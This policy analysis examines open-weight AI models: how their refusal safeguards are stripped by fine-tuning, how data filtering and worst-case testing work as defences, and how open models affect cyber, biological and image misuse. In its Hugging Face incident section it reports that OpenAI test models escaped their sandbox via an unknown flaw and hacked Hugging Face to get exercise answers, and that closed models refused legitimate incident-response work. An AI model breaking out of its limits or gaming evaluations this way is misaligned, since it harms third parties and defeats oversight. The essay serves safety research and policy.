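A developer can also improve a model's hacking without copying a closed model. An exploit either works or fails, so a computer can check thousands of attempts and the model can learn from its successes. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which developers train a finished base model on chosen examples and tasks. Z.ai's statement shows that two months of post-training were enough to produce a new open-weight leader in cyber abilities, but it does not rule out distillation, which also happens at that stage.

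Distillation may therefore explain part of the pattern, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If open developers depend heavily on answers copied from closed models, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting the copying or by keeping their best models private for longer. If open developers rely mostly on their own training, these measures would have little effect, and the lag would depend more on how many chips those developers can get.

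## Whether safeguards can survive release

The months that defenders gain from the capability lag would matter less if open models had lasting safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model protects it with several layers of safeguards, most of which run on the company's own servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards trained into the model go with them, and anyone who downloads the model can try to remove those safeguards.

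### The layers around a closed model

When someone asks a closed chatbot to help break into a hospital's network, a filter, often a smaller model, checks the request and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. Another filter checks the answer. The company also sees the traffic, so it can notice a customer who keeps trying and close the account. CAISI calls the refusal training a model-level safeguard and the filters around the model system-level safeguards.

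| Layer | In a closed service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Built into the model | Still there until someone removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the company's servers | Optional, and easy to switch off |
| Monitoring | The company sees the traffic | None on a user's own machine |
| Bans | The company can close an account | None on a user's own machine |
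| Repair or withdrawal | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who choose to update |

Casper and colleagues give an example of the last row. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

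Companies that host open models can add their own filters and bans. These restrain some users, since few people own the servers needed to run a model like Kimi K3, but they don't restrain a group that runs the model on its own servers.

Closed services are not secure either. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But its testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, which had once taken minutes.

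### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. More training can therefore reverse it without making the model much less capable. OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that their altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on tests of general ability.

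Most users do not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because other people publish versions without them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well refusals withstand tampering. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models and scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). It counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack.

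Those 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than K3. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from frontier models may not work and often degrades them. So a lone amateur may well fail with the largest models. But it takes only one competent team to remove a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's result shows that such a team can succeed with a model of 120 billion parameters.

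Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that trains a model on its own records should therefore retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### What governments found before any tampering

Some open models refuse so few requests that misusing them takes little tampering. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

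GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when they gave it ten of ExploitBench's exploit-writing tasks, it never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. CAISI attributes this to safeguards that depend on openly malicious wording. A security team testing its own software might also ask for exploits, so a developer that trained the model to refuse such requests would also turn away defenders.

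In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless. It also left the American models' outer filters on and added none to GLM-5.2, because someone running it at home would have none. The comparison is therefore of the systems the public can use, and doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its models to refuse.

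GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models, though not as long as American closed ones. Someone planning an attack has good reason to remove a model's refusals, but protection against hijacking is more likely to survive release because it benefits whoever runs the model, such as a company whose agent reads its email.

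CAISI describes its misuse results as a "lower bound" because it tried only prompts and tested no version with the refusals removed. This may matter little for hacking, since GLM-5.2 already attempted the exploit tasks, but a version without refusals would probably answer more of the biology questions.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers first tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model until the safeguard holds. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers usually measure how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where each step adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples. Removing a safeguard that withstands more steps takes more computation.

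The early claims did not hold up well. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers of such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred. Five of the 21 models they tested were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened in different ways, and all five lost their safeguards. One used TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. Earlier outside tests had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and capable.

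This is probably because these methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. They mostly teach it to behave as if it had not, and a little further training brings the knowledge back.

### Leaving the knowledge out

An alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data. For the others, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a small model that checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

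The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood.

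Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they lacked certain facts but could still use text they were given. An attacker who can search the scientific literature could use a filtered model in the same way, although someone who has already found the right paper needs the model's help less. Adding a second technique, which disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics, made filtering more resistant to this attack. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

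O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their attack ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The research collection they used, together with its sister datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. If they are right, filtering stops people who have computing power but no expertise, and slows a well-funded group that can hire biologists.

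Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful for finding software flaws would probably end up with a model that was worse at programming. This weakens the proposal that American developers remove dangerous abilities from their models before publishing them. Doing so looks feasible, if imperfect, for biology, but nobody has shown that it works for cyberattacks, where governments have found the strongest open models most likely to help.

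### The best results of 2026

Two papers from 2026 improve on filtering whole documents. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and both use small models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect of the word-level filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for its use on large models. Undoing it through fine-tuning took about ten times as much effort as undoing a leading unlearning method.

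Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model match an unfiltered one. For their largest model, of about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with their method, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. Even 2 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels, and an attacker could collect that much ordinary medical writing in an afternoon.

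Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in Glarou and Jaggi's study but held for 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams measured failure differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, which it may partly achieve by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

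*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) directly challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result. It found that after a little preparation, which did not change the filtered model's answers, that model relearned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model. The paper concludes that the original resistance may have had little to do with the missing knowledge. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the filtered model still scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60% on questions that neither had trained on, and the comparison rests on three short runs. But the result does mean that a developer can't treat the 10,000-step figure as a guarantee.

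Tests on biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, show a similar pattern. In October 2026 UK AISI judged filtering in open protein models effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that fine-tuning partly restored abilities that the developers of Evo 2, a biological model, had filtered out. It describes filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them.

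Filtering is therefore the best available protection for published weights, but it is only partial. UK AISI said in August 2025 that no current technique offers hard guarantees, but that several together can meaningfully reduce risk. Results since then support both claims.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still test what tampering would achieve. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI set out to build the most dangerous version it could and keep it private. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

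Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with good training software, the skill to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking exercises. They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

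The biology training considerably improved the model's performance, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The altered gpt-oss still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and led by one point on the other. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally outscored the other open models, though often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested it separately, found it about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1.

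The cyber training had almost no effect. Without hints, no version completed any of the simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as spending too long on slow commands or stopping too early, and few came from gaps in hacking knowledge. This was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it also suggests that a model that improves at long tasks in general will improve at attacks even without cyber training.

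OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in any of these areas. The company inferred that releasing the weights would add little to existing dangers and published them.

This was a better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, which is a poor guide to what an attacker could turn it into. The comparison was also cautious, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models and so probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. The results on filtering were less encouraging. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well in biology as a similar one without the reduction, so halving the data on a subject is evidently much weaker than removing it.

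### What a test on one date cannot settle

One team tried and failed to make the model dangerous in the summer of 2025. The weakest step in the argument is concluding from this that the model is safe to publish, since that has to remain true for as long as copies exist.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may still have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting an attack among several cooperating agents. They also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which an attacker might try to do.

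Each of these gaps can close after release without any change to the weights. Someone could publish a better dataset, or a program that helps a model keep track of a long task. Larger token allowances have already let the same closed model complete hacking tasks several times as long. GovAI notes that restoring a filtered ability has historically taken time and skill, and coding agents can now supply some of both. Falling prices could also let many more groups afford an attack. If the cost of OpenAI's imagined attack started at $1 million and halved every year, it would be $125,000 after three years.

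However, a published model does not necessarily add more danger over time, because newer models replace it. By the summer of 2026, an attacker would have had little reason to spend money improving gpt-oss when K3 was available. The harm that gpt-oss adds beyond existing tools may have shrunk even as its absolute abilities grew. But this defence of releasing a model works only because another developer released a stronger one, and that developer could have made the same argument. Wallace and colleagues recognise that these small increases in danger can add up, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds.

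Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a related criticism. They call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" that is tied to the company's own rules and has no outside oversight. SecureBio's tests provided some outside check, but OpenAI chose the threshold and made the decision. The critics add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

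A developer could allow for future progress by requiring that the most dangerous version of the model it can build score well below the threshold. If that version scores just below it, a modest improvement in tools would carry the model over. Nobody can reliably say how large the margin should be, but it would need to be larger for hacking, where general improvements help directly, than for tasks that depend on knowledge the model never learned.

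A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, starting with access through the developer's own service, where filters, monitoring and bans still work. Z.ai took a step in this direction when it delayed GLM-5.3's weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

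## Who gains more from open models: attackers or defenders

Once a model's weights are public, criminals and the people trying to stop them can download the same model. Which side gains more depends on what each could already do without it and on how quickly defenders can act. The answer may therefore differ for hacking, biological weapons, and sexual images made without consent.

### Counting only what a release adds

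A fraudster can use an open model to write a convincing email, but a closed model or a fluent accomplice can write one too. Researchers who blamed open release for every AI-written scam would overstate its cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk instead, by comparing an open model with closed models and older technology such as web search. They adapted their six steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The examples here concern spear-phishing, which means sending scam messages tailored to a particular victim:

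1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster works differently from an intelligence service.
2. Describe the existing risk. Fraudsters sent tailored scams long before open models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter out suspicious messages.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If the filters catch AI-written messages as well as human ones, better prose adds little.
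5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any new risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it. The gaps also help explain why researchers disagreed. In biology, some pointed out that open models give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, while others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims are true, but neither establishes how much easier an open model makes an attack.

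Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not account for the benefits of release and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### A baseline that rises with each release

Assessors compare a new model with existing tools, including earlier open models, so the baseline rises every time somebody publishes a better model. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues called OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss a moving target.

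Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task using only the internet, and each new open model raises that figure by one percentage point. After ten releases the figure is 12%, six times the starting level, yet each developer could truthfully report that its model added only one point over the previous one.

The framework does not require this mistake, because it allows comparison with any reference point, including a hypothetical one. The right reference point depends on who is deciding. A single developer has good reason to compare its model with those already public, because withholding its own would leave the others available. A government writing a rule for all developers can affect the whole series of releases, so it should also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date before the series began.

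### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for one kind of cyber misuse, finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. The researchers knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. They said their judgment assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

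There is now evidence of criminal use. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model work through an attack largely by itself. Developers built these programs to test an organisation's defences with its permission. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

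The agency says attackers' costs have fallen largely because these frameworks are easy to obtain and can be used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once, but the agency says they give a typical attacker no new capability and the attacks exploit no new kind of weakness.

Attacks that use only old techniques can still do more harm if they become cheaper. Suppose a gang can afford to probe 100 companies by hand, and one in 50 has left a password exposed. The gang will get into two. If an AI agent lets it probe 5,000 for the same money, it will get into 100. So AI does seem to have added risk on the framework's fourth step, mainly by increasing the number of attacks.

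The increase is recent. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of flaws that software makers were patching.

The agency is fairly reassuring about the fifth step, ease of defence. The frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. But organisations have known about these practices for years, and those that never adopted them are most at risk. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long".

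### How many attacks depend on open weights

The NCSC's statement mentions open models and resold access together and gives no share for either. The difference matters, because resellers can supply closed models too. An attacker can also use an open model without ever downloading it:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who could notice the misuse | What would change if the developer had kept the weights private |
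|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open model and runs it on their own machines | Nobody | The attacker would need another model |
| Uses an open model through its developer's API | The developer | Nothing, if the developer still sold access |
| Rents an open model from another company | The hosting company | The attacker would have to go to the developer |
| Uses a closed model through a reseller or a stolen key | The closed model's provider | Nothing, because the weights are already private |

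Only attacks in the first and third rows depend on published weights. An attack in the second row involves an open model, and a newspaper would probably say so, but the developer could have stopped it by closing the account.

One well-documented campaign belongs in the second row. An attacker based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The attacker used an AI agent that ran on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own API. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about the campaign because the agent accidentally exposed the attacker's files online. All of the agent's independent attempts failed, and the confirmed data thefts, from three organisations, came from manual attacks.

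The same attacker had also arranged access to American models through an intermediary. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks these obstacles probably led the attacker to choose the most permissive model available. If so, a closed provider's controls worked on its own service but caused the attacker to switch to another one.

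Investigators rarely get such a clear view, partly because criminals who sell hacking tools misdescribe them. The sellers of a toolkit called Xanthorox advertised it as custom-made offensive AI, but ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that it ran on public models, including Google's closed Gemini. Google has also found intermediaries who give attackers anonymous access to premium accounts. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that offer both jailbroken and custom models, and buyers may not know which kind they are using.

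The public cases are also a biased sample. A closed provider can report on the customers it catches, but nobody can compile such a report on models running on criminals' own servers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's threat reports cover only misuse of Anthropic's models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. A small number of attacks traced to downloaded weights is therefore poor evidence that few attackers use them.

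### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a defender relying on an open model, and it also shows how hard attribution is. The attacking AI agent uploaded a rigged dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's servers, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 actions, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

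According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the staff first tried the closed models Claude Opus and Fable. The models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty in 2024, noting that searching for software flaws is not in itself misuse, so a provider has to guess the purpose. The staff then used an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which helped reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

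Even with the full log, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing both on hacking exercises, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, people could easily have counted this as an attack by an open model.

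Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a team responding to an incident cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the account of the refusals is specific. It is also consistent with OpenAI's later decision to admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

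If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send an outside company a log containing its own credentials. A bank or ministry that is not allowed to send such data abroad has the same problem, however helpful the foreign provider is. David Sacks argued after the incident that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Lifting those limits would also help attackers who use the American services. Hugging Face said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

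Not every defender can follow that advice. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a company without expensive servers could follow it, and another replied that four small "Spark" machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough. But someone must set them up, and a company that has left its passwords exposed is unlikely to have done that.

Defenders with access to frontier models can achieve a lot with them. The UK government spent £13,000 on tokens for a month-long search for weaknesses in nine of its organisations, and repaired all the critical weaknesses it found. Work like this is most useful before open models catch up. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, expected in the summer that open models would soon be able to do the kind of hacking that OpenAI's models carried out.

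For now, open models probably help cyberattackers more than defenders, mainly because so many organisations neglect basic security. A competent security team can gain at least as much as an attacker, since it can use the same model to find flaws in its own systems and then fix them. The reassuring verdict of 2024 rested on the assumption that defenders would have better tools, but at Hugging Face they did not until staff turned to an open model. Restricting open models would therefore also deprive defenders of a useful tool, and attackers could still buy resold access to closed models.

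### Biological misuse

The threat here is a small group that wants to make a dangerous virus or toxin but lacks some of the necessary knowledge. Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps, comparing how well people do with and without it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024, which both found that a language model did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack compared with using the internet.

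These studies tested access to information, which is only part of making a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, and that defences may be stronger at later stages, such as obtaining materials. If they are right, even a model that answers every question correctly may not help a novice much. But a newer model could also help with the later stages, for example by working out why an experiment failed, and a study that tests only access to information would not measure that help.

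The models in those studies were also much weaker than the open models of 2026. OpenAI's tests of a deliberately altered gpt-oss are more relevant to open release, but they scored the model's answers and did not measure whether the model helped people do more in a laboratory.

A more useful trial would have three groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its usual safeguards, and the last an open model with its refusals removed. If the two models were about equally capable, the difference in performance between the last two groups would estimate what publishing the weights adds. Researchers could repeat the trial each year with the same tasks to keep the baseline fixed.

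Current evidence does not show that open models have made a biological attack more likely. It gives even less reason to think that they help defenders more than attackers, because defenses against a new virus take time to develop and vaccine researchers could get vetted access to closed models. Developers have good reason to filter knowledge of dangerous viruses out of general models before release, even though determined attackers may be able to restore some of it, because the possible harm is so large and defenders gain little from a general model having that knowledge.

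### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues were firmest about sexual images of real people. In 2024 they judged that open image models posed "considerable marginal risk" of such images being made, and that good defences looked hard to build.

People were making such pictures with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler AI techniques. Open image models made it easier to target a chosen person. A user can fine-tune one on photographs of a classmate or a celebrity and share the result, and then someone with no technical skill can make as many images as they like. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents of this kind, and say that people had made vast numbers of such images with open models in the two years before their paper.

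Open weights matter more for making sexual images of real people than for hacking. The provider of a closed image model can block requests for such images, while users of an open model can easily get around its restrictions. The models also need little computing power, and many run on a phone or laptop, so a developer that has published one cannot stop a teenager from using it to make these images at home.

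People have also used open image models to make sexual images of children. Kapoor and colleagues judge that the volume of AI-generated material could overwhelm the police units that investigate it. Laws against such material already exist, so the weak point is the capacity to enforce them.

Defenders are most effective when they limit distribution. Social media companies can remove known images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms. Sites that host fine-tuned models can take down those made to produce sexual images of particular people, and Kapoor and colleagues consider this feasible and justified. These measures do little about sharing through encrypted or anonymous channels. Victims also cannot use an image model to defend themselves the way a security team can use GLM-5.2.

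Attackers have therefore clearly gained more than defenders from open image models, and the harm added since before these models existed is large. But blocking the next release might not help much, because the old models still work. A new model may add little harm unless it makes more realistic images or is easier to use than the ones already on people's laptops. Pressure on hosting sites and platforms is likely to achieve more now than keeping one more image model closed.

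### Finding out which model an attacker used

The missing information about cyberattacks is fairly simple. Incident reports would need to record which model the attacker used, whether anyone had altered it, and whether the attacker ran it privately or through a service. The NCSC could begin by reporting the use of open models separately from the use of resold access, where it can tell them apart. Providers of closed models and companies that host open ones could publish comparable counts of the accounts they shut down for hacking.

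None of these counts would include attackers who run a model on their own machines. If police recorded whether each computer they seize contains model files, and which ones, they could make a first estimate of how many attackers depend on downloaded weights. The estimate would be imperfect because careful criminals get caught less often. In cases involving sexual images, the same records would show whether offenders mostly use a few old models or move to new ones as developers release them.

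These figures could change which side has the stronger case on hacking. If most attackers turned out to use resold access to closed models, withholding weights would prevent few attacks, and closed providers would have to explain how so many criminals got accounts. If most turned out to run downloaded models, each new release would deserve much closer scrutiny, especially if attackers switched to it within weeks.

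## Whether promoting open models delivers what governments want

Governments that promote open models hope for influence abroad, models that reflect their own values, cheaper AI for their businesses and a lasting AI industry. Chinese open models have spread widely since 2025 and have helped lower the price of AI. It is much less clear that they have changed anyone's political views, that their developers can afford to keep giving them away, or that government promotion contributed much to their success.

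### Chinese models lead in use, American ones in revenue

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, just as the US government published its plan to lead in open models. By March 2026 they were 428 million downloads ahead. Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of new derivatives published in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

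Later download and traffic figures are consistent with this. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives Hugging Face's download counts for 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter.

American models do better on measures closer to commerce. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) reports what OpenRouter's customers spend on software implementation, the platform's largest spending category. For *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched US patents and patent applications for model names.

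| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, as reported in August | Qwen 2.045 billion | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | CCPIT |
| Tokens through OpenRouter's nine most-used models, week to 22 November 2026 | 111 trillion | 19 trillion | Yicai Global |
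| Top model's share of spending on software implementation | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 10.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 22% | Chen |
| Mentions in US patents | Almost none | Frequent | Jin and colleagues |

The patent figures probably understate American companies' use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues, who found that researchers at those companies discuss Chinese models openly in their papers, suggest that legal review and political caution keep the models' names out of patents.

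Chinese models have a large lead among researchers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at papers that used a single family of models. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up half. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of these papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%.

American developers build on Chinese models too. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's summary of a Hugging Face report (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). Some of these only converted a model to run well on a particular chip, which is weaker evidence of dependence than building a product on Qwen.

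### What downloads and tokens measure

Download counts tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones, because Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. A company whose testing system fetches a small Qwen model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month, even if it uses the model only for tests. A cloud company that fetches Kimi K3 once and serves it to a million customers would add one download.

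This matters for Qwen because its lead comes mainly from small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded about as often as all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

Counts of derivative models vary with the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August.

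Tokens are a better measure of use, because someone has to run the model to produce them. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These figures imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models.

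Most of those tokens come from AI agents, which resend their instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens and the average agent conversation ran to 112 turns, or about 9.7 million tokens in all. Human conversations averaged 3,500 tokens per request and six turns, or about 21,000 tokens. One agent working on a program can therefore use as many tokens as more than 400 human conversations. Customers have good reason to run such agents on the cheapest model that can do the job, and to pay for a closed model when mistakes would be expensive. A single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, nearly a third of the total.

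OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude traffic through developers' own services, large cloud contracts, consumer apps and private servers, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models to save money. On another platform, Vercel, open models handled nearly a third of requests in June 2026, according to Long in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Vercel's figure counts requests, so long requests from agents do not inflate it in the same way.

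### Whether a model carries its country's values

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the political restrictions trained into them.

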